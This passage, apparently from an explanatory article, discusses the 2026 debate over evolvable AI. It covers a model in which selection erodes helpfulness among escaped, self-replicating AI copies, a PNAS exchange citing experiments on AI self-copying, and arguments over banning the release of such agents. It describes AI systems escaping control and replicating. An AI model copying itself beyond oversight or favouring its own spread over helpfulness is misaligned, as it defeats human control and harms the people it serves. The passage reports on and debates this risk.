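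Domestication might still limit what escaped copies do. One commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, and expects the same of AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, selection can erode helpfulness. If helping people reduces a lineage's growth by 5 per cent in each generation and brings no advantage, the ratio of fully helpful copies to selfish ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. This requires some selfish copies to be present, and each generation in the model is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes months.

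In July 2026 the journal PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. The response cites experiments by Air and colleagues, among others, as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves, which makes uncontrolled evolution possible even though the ability did not itself evolve. It also argues that governments should act before the danger is certain, because the worst outcome is so severe. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that such precaution can also do harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more practical criticism that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until somebody defines measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment is evolvable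 enough to need controls.

Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and would be very hard to eliminate completely. He expects a long arms race that neither side wins, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is an argument against human extinction, but a parasite that spares its host can persist for a very long time.
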